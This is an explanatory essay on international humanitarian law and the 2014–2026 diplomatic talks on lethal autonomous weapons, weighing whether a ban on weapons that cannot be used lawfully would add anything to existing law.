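# Would banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law add anything to existing law?

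## Existing weapons law and the two-tier proposal

An autonomous weapon is one that finds and attacks a target by itself once someone has switched it on. States have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Most of those that want new rules favour some version of a two-tier design, which would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL) and restrict all the others. IHL consists of the treaties and custom that limit how the parties to an armed conflict may fight.

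The ban in the first half of that design seems to repeat existing law on use, because using a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already unlawful. A ban could also cover acts before use, such as developing, stockpiling or selling the weapon. It could name particular kinds of system and so settle arguments that the general rules leave open, or bind states that stayed out of the older treaties. Whether a given draft would do any of these things or only repeat the law depends on its wording and on how much the law already covers.

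### What the law already forbids

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, is the fullest written statement of the rules. More than 170 states have joined it. Some of its rules prohibit weapons because of their nature, and others govern individual attacks, whatever weapon is used.

Article 35(2) forbids the use of weapons whose nature is to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, meaning harm to enemy fighters beyond what any military purpose calls for. This rule has little to do with autonomy, because it concerns what a munition does to a body, and a self-guiding drone can carry an ordinary warhead. Article 51(4), on indiscriminate attacks, is much more relevant. It covers attacks with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. The International Court of Justice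 treated the same idea as general law in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, writing that states must never use weapons incapable of distinguishing civilian from military targets.

Few weapons fail that test outright. For example, a drone might attack anything with the heat and outline of a heavy vehicle, without being able to tell a tank from a bus. Launching it over a city would be an indiscriminate attack, but launching it over open desert that holds only an armoured column may well be lawful. Lawyers usually judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. That leaves some room for dispute, but on most readings this drone has lawful uses, so a ban confined to weapons with none would probably not cover it.

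The rules on attacks would still apply to the drone. The principle of distinction, in Articles 48, 51 and 52, requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Article 52(2) defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank or a warship qualifies by its nature. Other objects, such as a school where troops are sleeping or a bridge on a supply route, qualify through their use, purpose or location. A sensor may recognise a tank from its shape, but a school's shape does not show whether troops are using it.

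The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the attacker has to compare them in advance, using the information available at the time. The precautions rule in Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm looks excessive.

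These are duties of people, and a person using an autonomous weapon may have to carry them out at launch, perhaps hours before the strike and without knowing exactly what the weapon will hit. The Protocol sets no numerical limit on that delay or on the area the weapon may search.

Existing law also includes the Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the version in Article 1(2), people in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Some lawyers think the clause could count against a weapon by itself. Others think it only stops a state from arguing that whatever no treaty forbids must be allowed.

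### Use, review and manufacture

Nearly all of this law governs the use of weapons. Article 36 applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, and requires the state to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances.

The article requires states to find out whether a weapon would be unlawful, but it does not expressly ban them from finishing, keeping or exporting one that fails the review. A state that reviews honestly will seldom want to buy a weapon it could never lawfully use, so for such states the practical difference between a duty to review and a ban on making the weapon may be small. The difference is larger for a state that reviews badly or not at all. Since no rule requires states to publish their reviews, outsiders can rarely tell which kind of state they are dealing with.

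States outside the Protocol must still follow customary law, which arises from general practice that states accept as law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a numbered list of customary rules in 2005, and most of the Protocol's rules on weapons and attacks have counterparts in it.

| Rule | Additional Protocol I | Customary rule in the ICRC's list | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
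| Unnecessary suffering | Article 35(2) | 70 | Use of a weapon |
| Distinction | Articles 48, 51(2) and 52 | 1, 7 and 8 | Attacks |
| Indiscriminate attacks and weapons | Article 51(4) | 11, 12 and 71 | Attacks and the use of a weapon |
| Proportionality | Article 51(5)(b) | 14 | Attacks |
| Precautions in attack | Article 57 | 15 to 21 | Planning and carrying out attacks |
| Legal review | Article 36 | None | Study, development, acquisition and adoption |
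| Martens clause | Article 1(2) | No numbered rule | Cases that no treaty covers |

The United States, India, Israel, Türkiye, Pakistan and Iran are outside the Protocol, while Russia, China, Britain and France are parties. The United States has criticised the method behind the ICRC's list, but it accepts distinction, proportionality and the ban on indiscriminate weapons as binding. The main obligation that non-parties lack is therefore legal review. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, called reviews a legal obligation for "many states" in a January statement, which concedes that they are not one for all. The Pentagon has required reviews since 1974, but as its own policy.

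### The Convention and the two tiers

The CCW dates from 1980, and most of its rules on weapons are in five protocols. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state chooses which protocols to accept but must accept at least two when it joins. The protocols deal mainly with the use of weapons. Advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers because it came before any army had deployed them widely. That protocol bans using and transferring the lasers but does not cover making them.

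The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), a report from the Associated Press, concludes that any deal was therefore likely to be limited to weak terms that every party would accept. The forum's attraction is that the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Türkiye all belong, so a protocol they accepted would cover the armies most likely to field these weapons.

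The CCW talks call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), characterises a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A drone that is released over an area and dives on whatever its sensors match to a stored profile, without further human input, is therefore a LAWS, while a drone that a soldier steers onto a truck by video is not. The wording does not require artificial intelligence in the modern sense, so a fairly simple system could meet it.

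Under the two-tier proposal, states would prohibit the first tier of autonomous weapons outright. They could keep all the others, which form the second tier, on conditions such as limits on what the weapons may attack, where and for how long, and enough human judgement and control to keep the attack lawful.

Supporters disagree about what the first tier should cover. The narrow version bans only weapons that nobody could use in compliance with IHL, so the question of whether a ban adds anything to existing law applies in full. Wider versions also ban systems that existing law does not clearly forbid, such as those that target people. All of these versions are called "the two-tier approach", so a state's support for it does not by itself show which version the state favours.

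### From expert talks to an agreed text

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties first agreed on a mandate on the subject in 2013, held informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, and set up the GGE at the 2016 Review Conference. The GGE began work in 2017 and is open to all parties, so despite its name it is as much a meeting of diplomats as of experts.

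The GGE had already included the narrow first tier in the conclusions it adopted by consensus in May 2023. The Group agreed that states must not use weapon systems based on these technologies if those systems cannot be used in compliance with IHL. It added that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and should train operators. The conclusions are not binding, but they show that the states most hostile to a treaty, including Russia and the United States, had accepted the content of the core prohibition, as a statement about use, three years before the 2026 conference.

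In November 2023 the parties gave the Group a new mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The final words let states work on what looked like treaty language without agreeing that it would become a treaty. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament, calls the mandate "a carefully crafted formula". The Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the Group from 2024 to 2026. In 2024 he put forward a rolling text, a single draft that he revised after each round of comments, and the Group worked on it for the rest of the mandate.

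States also took up the issue in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution and no state has a veto, but resolutions are not binding. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. Resolution 79/62, adopted in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, set up two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025. These were open to every UN member, including the several dozen that have never joined the CCW. In November 2025, 156 states supported a further resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The United States voted against it, having voted for the two earlier resolutions. Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition of campaign groups, cites the support of 156 states as evidence of demand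 for a treaty.

The resolutions asked for reports, consultations and further work, which a state could support while thinking existing law sufficient, so those totals don't measure support for a ban. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) published a better count, in which over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. That is barely more than half of the 128.

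The Group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and adopted its final report by consensus on the last day. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft of the report from 7 July and a revised draft from 3 September. The following week the Group's Chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to the committee preparing the Review Conference. According to an automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the agreed elements include: a characterisation of LAWS, an affirmation that IHL and its prohibitions apply to them, a requirement of human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk over a system's life, and provisions on responsibility.

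In den Bosch called this "a monumental result". At the same meeting, Austria's delegate found the level of ambition "quite below our expectations" and complained of deletions that a few delegations had proposed at the last minute. The two judgements are compatible, because states with very different aims had never before agreed on so much text about these weapons, but they did so partly by removing what the most reluctant states would not accept. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) called the report "significantly watered down" but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiations.

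The Group recommended that the Review Conference consider and endorse the set of elements, still without prejudging its nature, and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Before it met, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed launching negotiations, according to ABC News. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted a binding agreement within the year. By the end of the week, about 100 states supported binding rules, according to *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

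None of that could overcome a veto. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates talked informally, without observers such as the European Union. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, takes these details from reports by Politico and the American broadcaster NPR.

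*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a Geneva group that wants a treaty, and his account is partisan in tone but specific about the sequence of drafts. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. By then delegates were also arguing over what a protocol would be for, including whether it would add anything to existing law. Under one heavily qualified sentence in the negotiating text, it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

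On Friday 20 November, the last scheduled day of the conference, the proposals moved from a "framework protocol" to an ordinary protocol, and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. The talks ran through the night. At about two in the morning, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, attributed the objection to "some countries", without naming Russia, in remarks to the news agency AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

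On 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems, under international humanitarian law. The work is to take two years, and the Group of Governmental Experts is to report back in 2028. The mandate does not mention or exclude a legally binding instrument, so the result could be a sixth protocol or a set of optional guidelines.

Reactions depended on what people had hoped for. The Swiss government welcomed "a significant step forward" (press release reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules.

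Since 2021, each new mandate has gone slightly further than the last. At the end of that year, the parties told the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 the task became elaborating a set of elements of an instrument, and in 2026 it became elaborating an instrument.

Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate may matter more than dropping "negotiate", because that phrase summarized the two-tier design. Thöni still described the coming work in two-tier terms, telling AFP that it should establish which weapons IHL allows states to forbid and which they can only regulate. But that is the president's reading, and a party that prefers an instrument without prohibitions can point out that the mandate does not call for any. In 2028, that party will have the same veto that Russia had this year.

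## The case that existing law is enough

Few governments reject a treaty on autonomous weapons outright. Stop Killer Robots counts about a dozen, including the United States, Russia and Israel (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The CCW decides by consensus, so any one government can block a treaty there.

Governments that oppose a ban usually argue that existing law is enough, but they can mean several different things by this. One is that international humanitarian law applies to every weapon, whatever its technology. A government may also believe that a new text could damage the general rules, that a ban would give up weapons that might spare civilians, or that states can spread good practice through legal reviews and shared policy. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a government can accept one without accepting the others.

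### General rules and particular weapons

An attacker may strike only military objectives, whether with a rifle, a guided missile or a drone that finds its own target. Hardly anyone in Geneva disputes this. Even the ICRC, which wants new rules, describes the existing ones as "technology neutral" in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025).

General wording also stays applicable as weapons change. The duty to distinguish civilians from fighters will still apply to the machines of 2040, but a rule that depends on a working description of a lethal autonomous weapons system, which states needed more than a decade to agree on, may fit them badly.

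Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then both at the US Naval War College, gave the best-known legal version of this view in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They distinguished between whether a weapon is unlawful in itself and whether a particular use of it is unlawful. They argued that even a system that cannot recognise a civilian is lawful in itself, because a commander could use it lawfully in remote desert or on the high seas far from shipping routes. The rules on attacks deal with its misuse elsewhere.

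Proportionality seems harder to reconcile with this view, because it appears to require a machine to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher thought people could do most of the weighing beforehand. A commander could set a ceiling on civilian harm for a given type of target. The system would then estimate the expected harm, much as armed forces already do before air strikes, and hold its fire if the estimate exceeded the ceiling. Since the value of a target can change during a battle, the ceiling would have to be cautious, or someone would have to keep updating it.

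The main objection to Schmitt and Thurnher is that circumstances can change after launch. A ceiling set at launch reflects what the commander knew then, and destroying a tank may bring little advantage if the battle it was driving towards ends an hour later. They can rightly reply that it is already unlawful to launch a weapon while knowing too little about the circumstances in which it will strike. But two competent lawyers could disagree about how much knowledge is enough, and IHL sets no numerical threshold. A rule can therefore apply to a weapon without giving a clear answer about it. This happened with blinding lasers. The rule against unnecessary suffering applied to them before 1995, but states disagreed about whether it forbade them, and settled the matter with a protocol.

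If nearly every autonomous weapon has a lawful use somewhere, the narrow version of the first tier, which bans only weapons with no lawful use, would cover almost nothing. Opponents of a treaty can therefore call such a ban pointless, and supporters can use the same reasoning to ask for a wider one.

### What a new text could damage

Lawyers sometimes read a treaty's list of prohibitions as complete. If a protocol forbids certain conduct with a defined class of weapon, a state may argue that the protocol does not cover a weapon just outside the definition, or that anything missing from the list is allowed. States that refuse to join could also claim that if a treaty was needed to create the rule, the rule cannot have bound them before.

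New vocabulary also causes problems. At the GGE's last session, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), the British delegate pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are common technical terms but have no distinct legal meaning. Ukraine, which supported the draft overall, asked whether one heavily debated paragraph was equivalent to the "never under any circumstances" formula in treaties on weapons of mass destruction. Ukraine warned that if it was not, the text would create another standard, and states would have to think further about its scope and limits.

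A protocol on LAWS could not formally lower the existing standard, because under Article 2 of the CCW nothing in the convention or its protocols detracts from a party's other obligations under IHL. It could still affect how officers and courts read the general rules. That risk seems real but moderate. It is smallest for a ban that copies the language of existing law, but such a ban would also add the least.

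### Weapons that might spare civilians

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the humanitarian argument for autonomy in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). A robot has no life to protect, he argued, so it can hold its fire until it is more certain of its target. It feels no fear or anger, and it may combine information from many sensors faster than a soldier can. In a 2018 paper for the GGE, the United States listed more modest benefits, such as munitions that deactivate themselves and software that improves estimates of a strike's effects.

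This hope becomes a legal argument under the precautions rule, which requires attackers to choose means that keep civilian harm low where feasible. If an autonomous weapon could destroy a rocket launcher beside a block of flats with less harm to the residents than artillery would cause, a commander who had both might have a duty under IHL to use the autonomous weapon, and a ban would remove that option.

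Armed forces seldom publish error rates, so it is hard to know whether such weapons perform better in combat. In one of the better-documented cases, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the crew supervising it fired. The technology is old, so the case provides little evidence about current software, but it shows that human supervisors can fail to catch a machine's error.

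The argument from accuracy has almost no force against the narrow ban, which covers only weapons with no lawful uses. A weapon that spares more civilians than the alternatives does have lawful uses. The argument is much stronger against wider proposals, especially a ban on every system that targets people. That ban would apply even to a machine that harmed fewer civilians than infantry would, so its supporters need a reason that does not depend on performance.

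### Good practice without a treaty

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, argued against a treaty on these weapons in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They expected armed forces to automate one function after another gradually, so it would be hard to say where a ban should begin. They also doubted that the states most likely to misuse the weapons would obey a ban. They wanted the United States to develop its own standards early, publish what it could, and work with allies until the standards became common practice.

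Autonomy's gradual arrival also counts against this plan, because standards that develop alongside the technology may end up permitting whatever armies have already bought. National standards can also change with the government. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days. By late September the Pentagon had published nothing, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report. The new version may well keep the requirement, but other states have no legal means of making the Pentagon do so.

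The most developed attempt to write shared standards on this basis is the *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to the GGE. Its subtitle describes prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of" IHL, meaning that they derive from existing rules. Digital Watch lists regulation on the basis of IHL separately from no further legal measures among the options that states put before the Group.

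Article 1 of the draft begins with the familiar prohibition on using weapons that are incapable of lawful use. It then bars states from designing an autonomous weapon to target civilians, to carry out engagements that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm, or to carry out engagements for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. States may develop only systems whose effects people can anticipate and control well enough to satisfy distinction and proportionality in the circumstances of use. Suggested measures include testing, legal review, and limits on targets, duration and area.

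Other articles explain how a commander might apply the general rules. Under Article 2, a combatant must rely on autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on the function's expected performance, the available alternatives and the urgency of the situation. Article 4 lists information relevant to proportionality, such as the likely numbers of civilians and military targets in the area while the weapon is operating. Article 5 includes the argument from accuracy, that commanders may need to consider an autonomous weapon when using it could be a feasible precaution.

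The design clauses go further than most of the law they are supposed to restate, since Additional Protocol I has no express ban on designing an unlawful weapon. The sponsors can answer that these clauses only help states carry out existing duties, since a state that may never use a weapon has no good reason to design it. Under Article 7, the articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation", which supports that reading. But then a state that ignored the design clauses would break no new rule. The draft is useful guidance for a government that wants to comply, but it gives other governments no new ground for complaint against one that does not.

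### The United States and its allies

The sponsors submitted the draft again in 2024 and 2025. Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had joined them by the 2025 version, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. When the last GGE session opened on 31 August 2026, Brazil spoke for 39 parties and called the draft report a sufficient basis for negotiations (United Nations, 2026). That group included France, Germany and Italy but none of the eleven sponsors, so the United States' NATO allies are divided on whether to start negotiating.

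At the Preparatory Committee in September, the United States asked for a mandate to spell out how existing international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to lethal autonomous weapons systems and to settle when states should review modified systems, according to the United Nations transcript. It also proposed that states voluntarily share information on how they meet their obligations. At the Review Conference it pressed for optional guidelines. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cites a Guardian report from shortly before the conference that Washington largely favoured leaving controls to individual states, in line with IHL.

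If experts need several more years to work out how the rules apply, the law is less settled than the word "enough" suggests. The United States can fairly reply that lawyers always have to work out how old rules apply to new equipment, and that clarifying a rule is different from adding one. Guidance that clarifies the rules would probably help any government that wants to comply. It would do much less to restrain a government that prefers a loose reading, because it would not be binding.

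The allies' positions differ somewhat from the American one, and the United Kingdom's is the closest to it. The UK has argued that existing IHL is a sufficient basis for regulation, and it did not back an Irish-led call in October for a negotiating mandate, according to the same Guardian report. In the September session it supported a clause on legal review but wanted the wording to stay close to existing legal requirements. It considered the clause particularly useful for encouraging states to exchange practice voluntarily.

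Australia was more flexible. It accepted nearly all the text then under discussion and spoke about what a future negotiation would need to settle. It also wanted systems to be adequately predictable, but the predictability requirement was dropped from the final text after American and Russian edits.

Japan told the Preparatory Committee that it wanted to work towards "rules that can command consensus". South Korea stressed the need to keep all major states in the process and warned against rival sets of norms. Neither argued there that existing law was complete. They seem to worry that the major military powers would stay out of a treaty, an objection that would no longer apply if the United States changed its position.

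### Russia's objection

Russia puts the burden of proof on those who want new rules. It told the Preparatory Committee that IHL applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions or prohibitions. It also said that LAWS already offer large advantages in the context of IHL, but its statement gave no examples. It complained in the committee's general debate about states and campaigners who use humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to justify prohibitions (United Nations, 2026).

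Russia accepts that human control is important for compliance with IHL, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. A respectable legal argument supports this position. IHL requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions, but it doesn't prescribe how they must organise this. A navy defending a ship against missiles may reasonably arrange control differently from an infantry unit in a town.

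But if each state also judges whether its own arrangements are good enough, the requirement has little effect on a state that judges itself leniently. Additional Protocol I requires Russia to conduct legal reviews, which could in theory provide a check, but other states would rarely see the results.

### Türkiye and the word "must"

On 4 September 2026, hours before the GGE adopted its report, Türkiye said it was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, according to the United Nations transcript. It repeated its view that the Group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. It also denied that the references to control and human judgement set any standard beyond existing IHL, or that they required constant direct control over a weapon.

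Türkiye also said it understood the clauses that use the word "must" to reflect existing obligations, and to apply to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. It pointed in particular to states that, like Türkiye, are not party to Additional Protocol I. It added that accepting the clauses did not mean acknowledging them as settled customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined.

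This is a problem for the argument that a treaty would only restate the law, which holds for every state only if every state already has the duties in question. If a "must" clause derives from the Protocol and is not also customary law, Türkiye may have no such duty, and a treaty containing the clause would give it one. If the clause is customary law, a treaty would merely repeat it, but Türkiye declined to acknowledge that it is.

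Legal review is the clearest example. Türkiye understood the clause to mean that each state would conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations, but a state outside the Protocol may have no obligation to review its weapons. On that reading, the clause would require such a state to conduct reviews only if another rule already did.

The best reply is that Türkiye refused to let this document count as evidence of custom, without denying that the rules are custom. If a government agrees to a sentence containing "must", that agreement could later be used as proof that it accepts the rule as law. A cautious legal adviser would guard against that even if they had no objection to the rule. On this reading, distinction and proportionality bind Türkiye as firmly as before.

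Earlier that week, Ukraine had given another reason not to put too much weight on which states have joined the Protocol, observing that some non-parties have developed effective legal reviews while some parties lack them. It regarded review as an emerging standard of international law, which the text might help to develop.

The reply removes the contradiction for the core rules on attacks, where the evidence of custom is strong without this text. It works less well for legal review. Ukraine's observation shows that a state can review its weapons without a treaty duty, but a state that does so by choice can stop. Türkiye's statement also did not separate the "must" clauses that are custom from those that are not, so other governments cannot be sure which ones it considers binding on itself. States that joined a protocol would owe the duties under the protocol itself, whether or not those duties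 are also custom.

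## The case for rules beyond existing law

From 2015, the ICRC asked states to limit autonomous weapons, but for years it left open whether the limits should be treaty rules, policies or shared practice. In May 2021 it decided they had to be binding. The ICRC (2021) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. States would restrict all others by type of target, duration, area and scale of use, the presence of civilians, and how well a human can supervise the weapon and switch it off.

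The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons comes almost entirely from existing law, which prohibits indiscriminate weapons. A user who cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike cannot direct it at a specific target. The ICRC therefore regards such weapons as already unlawful, and wants a treaty to clarify which systems fall into this category.

Existing law alone does not justify the ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC gave ethical reasons first, then argued that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violating IHL. But IHL does not forbid a weapon merely because using it risks violations, so the case for the ban also depends on the ethical argument.

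The ICRC's suggested limits on time and area help a commander judge a strike in advance, as IHL requires. Two of its other suggested limits are clearly stricter than IHL. An attacker may lawfully strike a building that enemy troops are using, but the ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. An attacker may also cause some civilian harm if it is not excessive, but the ICRC would keep these weapons away from civilians altogether. It based both limits on existing practice, since armed forces already mostly used such systems against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians.

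### What existing law already requires

The ICRC explained its legal reasoning more fully in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper it revised in December 2025. Because users have to judge the attack before they switch the weapon on, they must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, throughout its area and period of operation, would be lawful, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee. Nobody can assess an unlimited range of outcomes this way, so the user has to limit the range.

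Part of the case for new rules depends on what counts as an attack. If a swarm of drones makes twenty strikes in an hour, that could be one attack or twenty. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when a human activates the system, but acknowledges that views differ. The answer affects proportionality, because if the whole hour is one attack, a commander can weigh the total civilian harm against the total military advantage, and a strike that would be excessive by itself may be acceptable. The ICRC would allow a commander to count the wider advantage only when the strikes belong together, for example when several drones attack the radars of one air-defence system.

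A larger disagreement is about when a weapon is unlawful in itself. Schmitt and Thurnher think one possible lawful use, such as an attack in remote desert, is enough to prevent this. The ICRC requires that a weapon be capable of lawful use in *all* its normal or expected circumstances. If a drone built for fighting in towns cannot tell an army lorry from a civilian van, it might pass the first test but would probably fail the second. A ban on weapons that "cannot be used in compliance with IHL" could therefore prohibit almost nothing or a fairly wide range of weapons, depending on which test a state applies. The ICRC's reading would probably also rule out systems whose targeting keeps changing through machine learning after launch.

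Some scholars think this uncertainty is a reason for new rules. Laura Bruun, Marta Bo and Netta Goussac argued in a 2023 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that states need to spell out what IHL permits, prohibits and requires for autonomous weapons, because their agreement on the general principle leaves much of this unsettled. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, reaches a similar conclusion in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). Mako expects the ambiguity to persist without clearer standards for human control, because each state mostly assesses its own weapons.

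The ICRC observes that states disagree about which limits follow from IHL, and a legal review can only apply the law as the reviewing state reads it. The ICRC also concedes that a rigorous review should already produce many of the limits it wants, which opponents of a treaty could take as proof that the limits are redundant. A treaty would still help if it specified which reading states must apply. If it only repeated the disputed phrase, each state would keep its own reading.

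### Weapons that target people

By August 2026 the GGE had a draft that the ICRC considered a strong and sufficient basis for negotiations. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC still asked for two additions so that the text "does not merely restate the provisions of IHL". One would prohibit developing or using LAWS that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict the use of LAWS to targets that are military objectives by nature.

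The legal argument for the first addition is mostly about IHL's protection of fighters who surrender or whose injuries leave them defenceless. Soldiers have no single agreed way of surrendering. The ICRC's position paper lists Belgium and France among states that take a white flag to mean surrender, and Canada and the United States among those that take it to mean a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently, or move towards the enemy to get medical help. People can gain protection within seconds, and this can happen long after a commander has activated the weapon.

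An army that used such weapons in large numbers could expect them to strike many people already out of the fight. The ICRC thinks this might amount to denial of quarter, the prohibited practice of fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

An artillery shell cannot recognise surrender either, and nobody thinks artillery is unlawful for that reason. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a weapon's inability to recognise surrender need not rule it out if its targets had little time to surrender between launch and impact. The problem is much more serious for a weapon that spends hours searching for targets. On this argument, a strict time limit might be enough for some anti-personnel systems. A complete ban is simpler to apply, because nobody has to decide what the limit should be, but it prohibits some uses that IHL probably allows.

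The ICRC's other two reasons concern what happens away from the battlefield. Human rights law generally lets police use lethal force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, which requires a judgement about a particular person at a particular moment. The ICRC thinks autonomous weapons that target people would probably be incompatible with this. It also warns that such weapons could spread to armed groups, criminals and terrorists, who might modify them. It bases this warning on experience with other weapons, so the size of the risk is uncertain. If the risk is real, a ban on development makes more sense than another rule on use, because a group that already ignores IHL is unlikely to obey a new rule.

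### Accountability, human rights and dignity

Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch want the same ban on targeting people, but their case depends less on IHL. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots worries that talks focused on legal compliance may downplay the broader importance of human control over force. A ban defined by what IHL already forbids cannot by itself cover conduct that IHL allows.

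Human Rights Watch's main argument about accountability, made in *Mind the Gap* (2015), is that everyone might escape liability when an autonomous weapon kills civilians. If a weapon mistook a group of farmers for fighters and killed them, it would not have committed a crime, because it has no criminal intent. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, but here no subordinate would have committed one. The programmers and the manufacturer would not have intended the deaths, and lawsuits against them would face legal immunities and problems of proof.

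Governments usually reply that commanders and states are already responsible. This is legally correct for states, which answer for violations by their armed forces and cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software. It is also correct for commanders who deliberately misuse a weapon. A commander who releases a weapon over a market, knowing it cannot recognise civilians, is no less responsible than one who shells the market.

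Existing law is weaker where everyone has acted more or less reasonably. Humanitarian law does not make every mistake a crime, and if a guided missile hits a house because a fin broke, there may be nobody to prosecute. Autonomous weapons complicate this because people can foresee that errors will happen without foreseeing any particular one. A tester may know that the software misidentifies three vehicles in a hundred, an official may accept that rate, and the commander may hear only that the system passed its review. Perhaps none of them has the knowledge and intent that a war-crimes charge requires. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in *War Torts* (2016) that states should have to answer for serious violations of this kind even when no individual is criminally liable.

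So the accountability gap is narrower than *Mind the Gap* suggests. The core prohibition would do little to close it, because the weapon in this example may well have lawful uses and so fall outside the prohibition. Victims would gain more from duties to keep records, investigate strikes and pay compensation, and from a court that could hear their claims.

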